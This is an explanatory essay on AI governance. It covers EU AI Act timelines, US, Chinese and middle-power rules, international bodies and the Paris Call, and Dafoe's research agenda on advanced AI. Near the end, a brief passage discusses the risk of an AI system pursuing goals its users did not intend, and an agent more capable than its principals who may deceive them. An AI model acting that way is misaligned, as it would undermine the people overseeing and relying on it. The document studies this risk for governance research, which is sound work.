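The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk systems because standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up the national authorities that would apply the rules. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
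| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit assessment (originally 2 August 2026) |
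| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

The delay arose because decisions were split among many bodies. The legislators could set any date, but companies would have struggled to comply without standards that other bodies had not finished writing.

### The United States and China

The United States has no general federal statute on AI. Binding rules come from older laws for particular sectors, such as banking and medicine, and from states and cities. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The large developers among them must also publish safety frameworks. According to research that Schwab and colleagues cite, the incident rules have gaps because developers don't have to report near misses and nobody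 has to connect related incidents that are each too small to report.

In early December 2026, members of Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most capable models, and none was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how far they go beyond that:

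- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

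Schiff's bill would go further than the EU's Act, which lets developers release a general-purpose model without asking permission. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would fit the Hugging Face incident well, because it applies to what a model does to outsiders, whether or not the model is on sale. All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in force, so even if one passed, a developer would still answer to several authorities.

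China has had binding national rules for generative AI since August 2023. Its Interim Measures, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other authorities, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to companies that use a model only internally. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the government. The measures also require content to reflect "core socialist values". Since September 2025, further rules have required labels on AI-generated material.

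Gasser cites research that found a significant gap between China's strict written rules and the authorities' willingness to enforce them, given competition with other powers and economic trouble at home. That research is at least two years old, so enforcement may have changed since. The word "polycentric" also fits China less easily, because the Communist Party can overrule all seven authorities that signed the measures.

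### Twenty jurisdictions without a leading developer

In most countries, though, the strongest models in use come from abroad. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty such jurisdictions, the EU and nineteen others including France, Japan, Kenya and Peru. They call these "middle powers" because none hosts a frontier developer, but each matters as a market, a regional influence or a rule-maker.

Five researchers searched for laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. They included an instrument if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised part of it, such as generative AI, or if its provisions responded to risks specific to such AI. They left out companies' voluntary commitments, court judgments, and defence and national security. They sorted the provisions under four headings: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, banning things and detecting breaches, and reporting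 serious incidents. For each provision, they recorded who had to do what and with what legal force. When a completed search found nothing under a heading, they recorded the absence as a result.

This produced 101 instruments with 382 provisions. The instruments named 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI, which the researchers coded by origin and powers. Thirty-one were created for AI, 84 were older bodies that had since received a formal AI mandate, and 29 were older bodies whose work extended to AI without such a mandate. The largest groups were ministries and departments (53) and sector-specific regulators (33). Only nine bodies were dedicated AI regulators.

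Only four of the 31 new bodies can enforce anything, and one of those, in Kenya, has only been proposed in a bill. In these jurisdictions, bank supervisors and data protection authorities are more likely than AI agencies to have the power to penalise a company over AI.

A clear advantage of relying on an older body such as a bank supervisor is that it already knows its banks, has powers over them and can act without waiting for a new law. But it learns about problems through channels built for other purposes. If a model fails without causing a data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction, nobody may have to report the failure, however much harm it does.

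Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and the EU and Brazil accounted for more than half of those. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own, though these include France and Germany, where EU law applies directly. The pattern was strongest for evaluation. Sixteen jurisdictions had a total of 136 provisions on it, but only six of these were binding, and 90 allowed organisations to assess themselves.

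The rules also differ in which models they cover. South Korea and the EU both use the amount of computation in training, but South Korea's threshold is ten times higher and its rules add two further conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore count as carrying systemic risk in the EU, unless its developer rebutted the presumption, but would fall outside South Korea's category.

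The mapping is good evidence of what official texts contain, but weaker evidence of anything else. Its sample is not representative of the world. The four headings draw on documents from the EU, the OECD and the G7, so the EU's unusually complete coverage partly reflects the choice of measure. Because the study covers only general-purpose AI, it probably understates the role of older bodies. A count of every rule affecting a triage tool would include many authorities that have published nothing on general-purpose models.

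### The rules that already bind the hospital

Suppose the hospital with the triage tool is public and in an EU country. The high-risk rules are more than a year away, but a good deal of law already applies to the tool.

Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally counts as a medical device. Its vendor needs evidence that the tool is safe and performs as promised, usually has to pass an assessment by an outside body, and must report serious incidents after sale. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, sets conditions for using patients' records to train and run the tool. If the tool contributes to an injury, the patient may be able to sue the hospital for negligence, and the vendor may also face a claim. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a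 product, and an injured person does not have to prove that its maker was careless.

The AI Act will add to this, though it is unclear when. Its list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, and the rules for listed uses start in December 2027. But the tool is probably also a high-risk medical device, and the National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of regulated products whose rules start in August 2028. Under the Digital Omnibus, a tool in both groups should follow the assessment procedure in medical-device law, but the article on dates does not mention such tools.

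Systems already on the market are also exempt. If the vendor sells even one copy before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it changes the design significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030. The exemption could give a vendor a reason to put off thorough fixes. The hospital wants the vendor to fix the tool's poor performance on patients over 80, but doing so thoroughly might change the design enough to bring the tool under the Act.

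From December 2027, public bodies will also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using a listed high-risk system. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. The hospital would have to write down which groups the tool could harm and how the hospital would respond to that harm, then notify an authority of the results. It would not have to ask patients whether a 5% limit on missed urgent cases is acceptable.

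Supervision is also split. The AI Office supervises the developer's model, national authorities supervise the vendor's tool, and the data protection authority supervises the records. If five vendors have built triage tools on the same model and an update makes each tool slightly worse for older patients, each vendor might see too few cases to notice. Schwab and colleagues found no body in any of the twenty jurisdictions whose job is to combine reports across developers and look for such patterns. The AI Office's new reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose models could help, but only if one of the vendors suspects the model.

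### Does the definition exclude anything?

Gasser's definition of AI governance includes medical-device law, privacy law and liability law. An obvious objection is that it also includes almost everything else. "Matters associated with" AI systems could cover electricity tariffs for data centres, visas for engineers and the fire code for the hospital's server room. If all of these count, nobody can test the claim that a country's AI governance is weak, because the country's defenders can always cite another rule.

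Whether South Africa has AI governance depends on the definition. It has none by the test Schwab and colleagues used in their mapping. They found no qualifying instrument there, and the government withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026. But it has plenty by Gasser's test, because its privacy, consumer and medical law applies to AI as it does to other technology.

The objection is slightly overstated. "Collective" excludes one person's private choices, and "regulation" excludes forces that shape AI without anyone trying to steer it, such as a shortage of memory chips. But these limits do little to exclude the fire code.

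Gasser's approach suggests a reply. He says he avoids a sharp definition, and he aims to show the range of available approaches without evaluating them. Anyone surveying the field for that purpose should not decide in advance which rules matter, because the important ones may look minor. The laws that bind the hospital most tightly today, for example, barely mention AI. The interviews in the twenty-jurisdiction study provide two more examples. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but an expert there told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, a consumer agency's recommendation led businesses to make their chatbots identify themselves as AI. The researchers admit that they could not have detected the Japanese pattern without the interview, because their coding records legal form.

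The reply works for someone who wants to find out which rules affect a particular system, but not for someone who wants to count rules or compare countries. That person needs a test for what to include, as Schwab and colleagues did, and a different test will probably give different totals. A complete list also does not show how much each rule matters. A lawyer who used Gasser's definition to advise the hospital might find forty rules, from the privacy statute to a medical association's leaflet, and would still have to work out which of them anyone was likely to enforce.

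## AI governance as cooperation between states and international bodies

Scholars of international relations study AI rules that no country can make alone. Furendal and Lundgren (2026), in *Introduction to the Handbook on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, define global governance as the formal and informal arrangements "through which collective action is organized beyond the nation state". This covers both a treaty on AI and a group of officials who meet occasionally to compare ways of testing models. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, include regional as well as worldwide processes, so for them the EU AI Act is an example of global governance.

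Tallberg and colleagues, most of them political scientists in Stockholm, set out an empirical line of research, on what international arrangements exist and why they took the form they did, and a normative one, on whether those arrangements are democratic and just. In 2023, they found that scholars had mostly described the arrangements or given policy advice, and had done little to explain them.

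The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, keeps an inventory of AI initiatives. For 2015 to 2021, it listed 166 from international organisations and 154 from national authorities. The inventory counts a short declaration and a long statute as one initiative each, so the figures measure activity rather than influence.

### The case for an international level

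Tallberg and colleagues give two main reasons for making rules above the national level: AI's effects cross borders, and the companies that develop it operate in many countries. Their main example of a cross-border effect is autonomous weapons, which could upset the balance of power between states. The hospital with the triage tool illustrates the second reason. If the developer, the vendor and the hospital are in three different countries, the hospital's regulator may have no legal power to demand the developer's test results.

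Competition also discourages a country from acting alone. Suppose countries A and B each host a leading developer, and each must decide whether to require six months of testing before a model is released. Each government ranks the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | B requires testing | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A requires testing** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
| **A does not** | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

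A scores one point more by skipping the tests, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip them and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had tested. Tallberg and colleagues call this risk a regulatory race to the bottom and conclude that a level playing field could be in every country's interest. UN Secretary-General António Guterres used similar words in September 2026, telling competitors that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026).

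The argument depends on the numbers. A government that feared an accident at home more than falling behind would require testing whatever its rival did, and would need no treaty. But if the numbers are right, signing an agreement does not remove the temptation to cheat, so each side needs a way to check on the other. This is one reason so much of the diplomacy concerns testing and incident reporting. Rivalry between great powers over very capable AI is the most dangerous version of the problem.

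A third reason is that most countries have little say over the systems their people use. Guterres told the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries", as the United Nations in India (2026) reported. At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). UN membership gives a small country a voice in these discussions but no power over developers abroad.

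None of these reasons applies to every decision about AI. For example, a hospital, its patients and its national regulator should decide whether the hospital's board should tolerate a 5% rate of missed urgent cases, and international talks would add very little to that decision.

### A regime complex

AI has no organisation at the centre of its international rules, as trade has in the World Trade Organization. Tallberg and colleagues call these AI rules a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping arrangements with no clear central institution or hierarchy. The idea resembles Gasser's polycentric governance, but it concerns arrangements beyond the state, while Gasser's also covers city councils and professional associations.

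Research on other regime complexes, such as those for the environment and for genetic resources, suggests that early AI rules will shape later ones, that governments will take their proposals to whichever body they expect to be most sympathetic, and that separate groups negotiating at the same time may produce overlapping rules that contradict one another. The first has already happened. In 2019 the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, based its AI principles on the OECD's.

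New international rules do not always need a new treaty. Lawyers can reinterpret existing law, for instance by applying to autonomous weapons the rule that armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians. States can also amend an old agreement, as they did in 2015 by adding provisions on automated driving to a 1968 convention on road traffic, or they can create a new framework.

Scholars disagree about whether AI needs a central institution. A single body could not easily contradict itself, and governments could not play it off against a rival. It would also help small states, because a foreign ministry with two AI specialists cannot properly follow ten separate negotiations.

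The case for dispersed institutions is mostly about speed and the risk of error. A few willing governments can start work without waiting for the rest, and if their approach fails, it fails only for them. A central body that every major power had to approve might take years to set up, and its rules might be weak or designed for older models.

The United Nations reported in 2024 that its advisory body on AI had recommended a small AI office, far short of a world regulator, to support the body's other proposals, such as an exchange for technical standards. In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat. It could become the centre of international AI governance only if China's rivals joined; otherwise it would be one more part of the regime complex.

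It may be possible to centralise some tasks and leave others dispersed. Guterres took roughly this position in November 2026, according to the Chinese news report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). He said no single model of managing AI risks would suit every country, but asked for common terms and comparable evaluations. This seems sensible, because two countries can have different laws on medical AI without much harm, but incident reports lose much of their value if each country defines "incident" differently.

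### What each body can do

The main bodies and processes differ most in their powers. The entries for the first three come from *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, which gives their status as of March 2026.

| Body or process | Main function | Who takes part | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation on AI | States principles | All 38 OECD members and eight other countries | Adopted in 2019, since revised; not binding |
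| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | States principles | 193 countries | Adopted in 2021; not binding |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Binds states that ratify it | Signed by the EU and 18 countries | No ratifications as of March 2026 |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Assesses evidence | 40 experts | Active; gave a public warning in June 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Brings governments together | Open to every UN member | First met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 |
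| AI summits | Bring governments and companies together | Whoever the host invites | New Delhi in February 2026, Bridgetown in November |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Brings governments together and issues a voluntary code | Seven large democracies and the EU | The Paris Call of November 2026 cites it as groundwork |
| Network of government testing institutes | Develops and compares tests | Ten founding members, including the US, the UK and the EU | Active under a new name |

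The two recommendations are political commitments by governments. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, also offers "ethical guidance" to companies, but it has no authority over them. The United States was not a UNESCO member in 2021, so *What Does AI Success Look Like?* overstates the agreement when it describes UNESCO's text as the only international AI document that all recognised countries have agreed. Guterres made a competing claim for the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, which he called "the first universal agreement on AI governance" in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*.

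The Council of Europe's AI convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with an exemption for national security. A state that signs it declares an intention to join, but is bound only after it ratifies the convention, usually with its parliament's approval, and the convention enters into force. That requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Countries outside Europe can join, and Canada, Japan and Uruguay have signed. Unlike an EU regulation, the convention places its duties on states, which must then regulate companies through their own laws.

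The UN General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue together in 2025. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the dialogue gives each of them a voice, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the panel warned in June that AI could do catastrophic damage, whether it acted alone or people misused it. Neither body can make rules, but the panel could still matter a good deal to a government without its own AI experts, which would otherwise have to rely on what developers or larger states told it.

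The AI summits have no permanent membership, and each host sets the agenda. Their names reflect a shift in emphasis, from the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 to the AI Action Summit that France and India convened in Paris in 2025 and India's AI Impact Summit in 2026. At the 2024 Seoul summit, developers made voluntary promises called the Frontier Safety Commitments. The Hiroshima process, which the G7 began in 2023 under Japan's presidency, led to a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD now publishes reports in which developers describe how they follow the code.

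The network of testing institutes began in November 2024. The founding members not named in the table were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its name no longer includes the word "safety". Its members can agree on how to test a model and run the tests together, but the network cannot stop a model's release. Schwab and colleagues found that most of the institutes in the jurisdictions they studied cannot stop a release at home either.

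### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted leaders and AI executives, many of them by video, for a meeting that ended in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Governments have published different lists of its signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. These are probably new endorsements, since the Canadian page describes the declaration as still open. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is one of the ten companies on the Canadian list but is missing from the nine on the Dutch one, which new endorsements would not explain. Both lists include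 Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

The signatories made three main commitments:

- They will set up a common framework for evaluating the most capable models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and create a public repository for them.
- They accept responsibility according to their role. Developers will disclose known risks and put in place ways to shut down a model that is within their control.
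- They will share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

The shutdown commitment covers training and internal use. This matters because there are doubts about whether the EU's AI Act covers models that are still being tested. Other promises are looser. For example, developers will support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the text does not specify who decides when that is.

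China, the United States, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. It sets no shared limits on risk and no deadlines.

The American absence especially weakens the signatories' promise to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the obvious national authority would be American, but the US government has accepted no duty under the declaration to set such standards. In September 2026, President Trump had brought AI executives together to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*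 (2026).

Tallberg and colleagues describe three kinds of theory that could explain a result like this. Theories based on power predict that the strongest AI states will avoid rules that might limit their advantage, which fits the absence of the United States and China. Theories based on interests explain institutions by the practical problems they solve, such as a lack of reliable information about what others are doing. These fit the signatories better, because countries such as Finland and Sierra Leone benefit from seeing test results they would struggle to produce themselves. Theories based on ideas concern how norms spread, and could explain why so much of the wording comes from earlier processes in Hiroshima and Seoul. One declaration is not enough evidence to choose between the three. The power-based explanation would be weaker if the United States later signed without any change in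 its competition with China.

### The Secretary-General's call

Two weeks later, on 23 November, Guterres asked UN member states to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. He was speaking in Bridgetown, Barbados, at the close of a special summit on AI safety that the UN and the Barbadian government had organised. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses.

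The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that accountability must also reach the companies that build AI. He compared them to the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology, who had earned public trust because governments held them to account. In those industries, national authorities can refuse a licence and inspectors can visit a site, but Guterres's call did not create an authority with either power.

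Many delegates in Bridgetown were at least as concerned about capacity. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems could not protect its people. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, to guarantee countries a basic level of computing power. The summit's Call to Action asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Without enough chips and staff, a country could not comply with a framework that required it to test models.

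The deadline will be hard to meet. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. Most of the year he asked for will therefore come under his successor. A Secretary-General can urge states to negotiate but cannot make them, and the states with the leading developers least need a UN framework to have a say in how AI is governed.

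### What thirteen documents have in common

*What Does AI Success Look Like?* compared 13 documents from 2018 to 2025 to find out what supranational bodies mean by successful AI. Eight came from EU bodies, and the other five came from the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe.

A legal researcher on the Dublin team read six of the documents closely and labelled 75 important concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six. (The paper gives two different lists of the six. One includes the UN's report and the other has the Council of Europe's convention instead.) The team then ran all 13 documents through BERTopic, a program that groups sentences with similar meanings, and two members agreed on a label for each group. The team found 100 topics in the EU documents and 58 in the others, with 26 in common.

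Putting the results together gave 157 distinct concepts, which the team sorted into ten themes:

| Subject | Themes |
|---|---|
| Technology | Technical features, such as computing resources; qualities, such as robustness |
| Use | Areas of use, such as health care; areas of benefit, such as the digital economy |
| Risk | Risks that an organisation can manage, such as discrimination; shared harms, such as those to democracy |
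| Governance | Mechanisms within organisations; oversight by sector; legal rights and other mechanisms for society as a whole; general principles |

The documents agree that trustworthy AI is possible and that many kinds of stakeholders should help govern it, but they disagree on how far organisations should regulate themselves. The researchers also warn that different bodies use the same words for different values. For example, two governments can both endorse "human-centric" AI when one means individual rights and the other means social order, and they won't discover the disagreement until they have to apply the phrase to a case.

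The paper's best-known finding is likely to be the "regulatory turn" it describes in EU documents. Earlier documents concentrated on ethical principles, while later ones dealt more with compliance, risk classification and enforcement. Accountability, a central principle in the early guidelines, became less prominent, and the later texts contained little about the environment. But the later EU documents are the AI Act and guidance on applying it, and any statute will contain more about compliance than ethics guidelines do. The finding is good evidence that the EU moved from advice to law, but weaker evidence that EU officials now care less about ethics. It can't show a worldwide trend, since most of the non-EU texts remain non-binding.

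### Are declarations governance?

Most of what these bodies produce is therefore soft law. Critics object that an unenforceable declaration is not governance, because it gives leaders and companies good publicity while letting both go on as before. Declarations do count as governance under Furendal and Lundgren's definition, which includes informal arrangements, but this doesn't address the critics' underlying complaint that declarations change nothing.

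The long debate over autonomous weapons supports them. In 2019, the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them. Tallberg and colleagues reported in 2023 that the negotiators still had only a preliminary working definition of the weapons. Seven years after the principles were endorsed, in his speech of 24 November 2026, Guterres was still asking states to begin negotiating a binding agreement, and he described current wars as proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting.

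Defenders of soft law reply that it can prepare the way for binding rules, and the OECD's definition of an AI system is a good example. The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same wording as the OECD's non-binding 2023 version, and the Act's preamble says the definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations. The definition now helps determine which companies have legal duties in the EU. The Council of Europe used very similar wording in its convention.

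The borrowed definition is stronger evidence than the more familiar story that the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines led to its 2024 AI Act, because the borrowed words appear in the statute. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* presents the Act as a response to the limits of non-binding texts. That is plausible, but the order of events does not prove that the guidelines caused the law, and the Commission might have proposed one anyway.

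Differences in how decisions are made also help explain the two outcomes. EU institutions can pass a binding law without every member state's agreement, and they found the OECD's wording useful. The weapons talks work by consensus, so a few unwilling states can prevent a treaty. Soft law seems most likely to become binding when a body that can make binding law has a use for it, and much less likely when it needs the consent of the states it would restrain.

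By that standard, the Paris Call has better prospects in Europe and Canada than in the United States or China. Legislators in the signatory countries could turn its reporting format or shutdown commitment into law. Outsiders can check some of its promises before any such law passes. If the signatories have published comparable test results in a shared repository a year from now, the declaration will have changed what they do, even though nobody could force them to comply.

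## AI governance as steering the arrival of advanced AI

The Paris Call deals with the most capable models rather than with AI in general. One group of researchers sees those models and their successors as the main reason to have a field of AI governance. They expect AI to become much more capable than it is today, and see company rules, statutes and treaties as possible ways of getting through that change safely. The usual statement of this view is Dafoe's 2018 definition of the field as the study of how humanity can best manage the transition to advanced AI.

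### The 2018 agenda

In his research agenda, Dafoe asked readers to imagine that, a year from then, a leading AI laboratory concludes that a big push could give it superhuman abilities in strategic areas within 6 to 24 months. Those areas might include cyber-operations, persuasion, engineering and AI research. Nobody would know which abilities would come first or how hard it would be to make the systems safe, and rival firms and governments would have reasons to hurry. Dafoe describes the AI governance problem as preparing for this scenario and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

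He wanted the people who build and use such systems to have good goals and incentives, and enough time, training and support to act on them. For example, a well-intentioned safety team that gets two weeks to test a model does not have enough time.

The agenda's three clusters of research, which he compared to the work of building a city, cover different parts of the problem:

- **Technical landscape:** what AI could do, how soon and how suddenly, and what it would cost to make it safe. Researchers also ask whether outsiders could tell that a system is safe, because states that could not would struggle to check each other's promises.
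- **AI politics:** how firms, governments and the public will respond. For example, could surveillance make dictatorships more durable, and what might start or stop an international race?
- **AI ideal governance:** what people would build if they could cooperate, including which values it should serve and how to assure powerful parties that they would not lose by it.

The first cluster matters to the other two because governments have less time to respond if progress comes in jumps. Dafoe uses a simple formula to show one way this could happen. Suppose progress equals the smallest of three inputs, say computing power, algorithms and data, so P = min(X, Y, Z). If X is 0 while Y and Z are 1, progress is 0, and increasing Y or Z changes nothing. Raising X to 1 then takes progress from 0 to 1 at once. A government that tracked only Y and Z would get no warning. In practice, developers can partly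 substitute one input for another, so real jumps would probably be less abrupt.

Dafoe wrote for readers who already prioritized extreme risks, many of them in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He did not mean to imply that extreme outcomes were likely. In his early slides, he called it a misunderstanding to assume that people who pay attention to a technology's risks must think it does more harm than good.

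His boldest claim in the agenda is that the right institutions are plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with these risks. Necessity is easier to defend than sufficiency, because institutions can give safety researchers time and money but can't guarantee that anyone will find a way to control a very capable system. If nobody does, institutions would have to stop people from building such a system, and no existing body has the power to do that worldwide.

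### Forecasts that events have overtaken

Older texts on AI governance include forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. In 2018, Dafoe reported that AI experts saw about a 10% chance that AI able to transform welfare, wealth or power would emerge within a decade, and about a 25% chance within two. These figures came from a survey about when AI would be better than all humans at all tasks, and Dafoe warned that the respondents were not known to be good forecasters. His later chapter for an Oxford handbook gave corresponding figures of 8% and 22% for broadly human-level AI, and better than even odds by 2060.

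AI does not yet outperform people at every task, but it has reached several areas in his scenario sooner than such figures led people to expect. By December 2026, AI had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, and it was writing most of the leading developers' code and doing a growing share of their research. The case for preparing never depended on the exact percentages, but faster progress changes which preparations are useful, because a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate may come too late.

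### Four clusters of risk

Dafoe made the argument more fully in the first chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, which Bullock, Chen and colleagues (2024) edited. He groups the potential extreme risks into four clusters:

- **Inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism.** If AI does more of the work, workers could lose the economic position that helps sustain democracy. Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make a dictatorship very hard to overthrow.
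- **Great-power war.** Fighting could escalate faster than people could manage, or a state might attack first because it feared that a rival was about to overtake it.
- **Control, alignment and political order.** An AI system may pursue goals that its users did not intend. Dafoe compares this to the old political problem of controlling armies and corporations, which societies have solved only in part.
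- **Value erosion.** Competitors may give up something they value, such as safety, privacy or equality, because keeping it would put them at a disadvantage.

Value erosion is easy to overlook because it can happen without an accident or a malicious actor. A common objection is that two centuries of competition and new technology have left people richer and freer. Dafoe replies that this may have happened because industry needed workers, and later educated ones, so states had reason to treat their citizens well. If AI replaces human labour more than it makes that labour valuable, states will have less reason to do so. The disagreement therefore depends largely on which effect is stronger, an economic question that is still open.

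### Three ways of looking at AI

Dafoe uses three theoretical "lenses" to explain where these risks come from. Each places AI in a larger class of inventions whose history researchers can study.

| Lens | Earlier examples | What the history suggests |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technology | Steam engines, electricity | Growth, but also disruption, resistance from those who expect to lose, and military rivalry |
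| Information technology | The printing press, the telegraph | Concentrated markets, and shifts of power towards whoever controls information |
| Intelligence technology | Bureaucracies, markets, royal advisers | Better decisions, but trouble keeping the decision-maker's helper under control |

A general-purpose technology is an input to many activities and makes other inventions possible. Its peaceful and military uses are often hard to separate, which makes arms control difficult. Information technologies tend to favour a few large firms because the first copy of a product is expensive and later copies cost almost nothing. They can also change who has power over whom. The telegraph, for example, let governments direct ambassadors who previously had to use their own judgement.

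Dafoe considers the third lens the least developed and arguably the most important. It draws on the principal–agent problem from economics, in which a principal, such as a company's shareholders, relies on an agent, such as its managers, who may know more and want something different. With advanced AI, the agent could also be far more intelligent than the principal, who might not know what questions to ask. Societies have developed remedies for the human version, including audits and whistleblower protections, so Dafoe argues that social scientists should help with the AI version.

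The comparison has limits. Managers who deceive shareholders risk prison and disgrace, and it is unclear what would deter an AI system in the same way. Dafoe treats the claims he derives from the lenses as hypotheses for further study.

### Do existing institutions fit?

Many of these risks are externalities, meaning effects of one party's actions on others. A developer that skips a safety test saves time, while much of the danger falls on other people. Institutions can correct this by making the developer bear more of the consequences, but only if the institutions suit the problem. Dafoe asks whether an institution covers the right territory and subject, legitimately represents the people affected, has the technical and organisational competence, and has enough influence to change behaviour.

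Self-driving cars are fairly easy to regulate because traffic-safety agencies already cover most of the subject, though they need new ways to test software and must prepare for someone hacking a whole fleet. Software that predicts reoffending for the courts is harder to regulate because people disagree about what makes a prediction fair, so an agency would lack an agreed goal.

Rivalry between great powers is the hardest case, because no authority above them can enforce a bargain. Dafoe uses the war of attrition model to ask how much danger rivals might accept. Two players compete for a prize by increasing the losses both suffer until one gives up. In a standard version, each player knows how much it values the prize, but knows only that the other's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. On average, each player values the prize at 50 and suffers losses of about 17, a third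 of that value.

Now suppose that competing for the prize means risking nuclear war, and a leader thinks winning would improve on the present by as much as nuclear war would worsen it. Sacrificing the equivalent of a third of the prize then means accepting a 33% chance of nuclear war. That figure is an average in this model, and two players who both value the prize very highly would accept a higher risk, though Dafoe describes rational players as willing to go "up to" 33%.

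The calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast, since it assumes that leaders are rational and can see what risks the other side is taking. Dafoe thinks a real race could be much worse. If each side believes its own work is safer than its rival's, each will think the other reckless and take more risks in response.

Arms control offers some lessons, but he thinks military AI will probably be harder to control than nuclear weapons. AI has far more civilian value, and expertise in it is more widespread. A country with 300 nuclear warheads gains little from one more, whereas further advances in AI may keep adding to its power. And an inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other side's secrets.

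### Why the scope should be "expansive"

Dafoe concludes that a field dealing with a change on the scale of the industrial revolution must be "comparably expansive and ambitious". He also argues that problems in different areas share causes and remedies. For example, competition policy for AI companies and rivalry between the United States and China affect each other.

The size of AI's effects alone does not justify treating AI governance as one broad field. Electricity also changed nearly everything, yet different specialists took on wiring, utility prices and dam safety, and few people object to the lack of a single field of electricity governance. Dafoe's better argument is that AI issues share causes and remedies. This supports a broad field where the links are strong, such as those between chip exports and military AI, but gives less reason to include every local use of AI.

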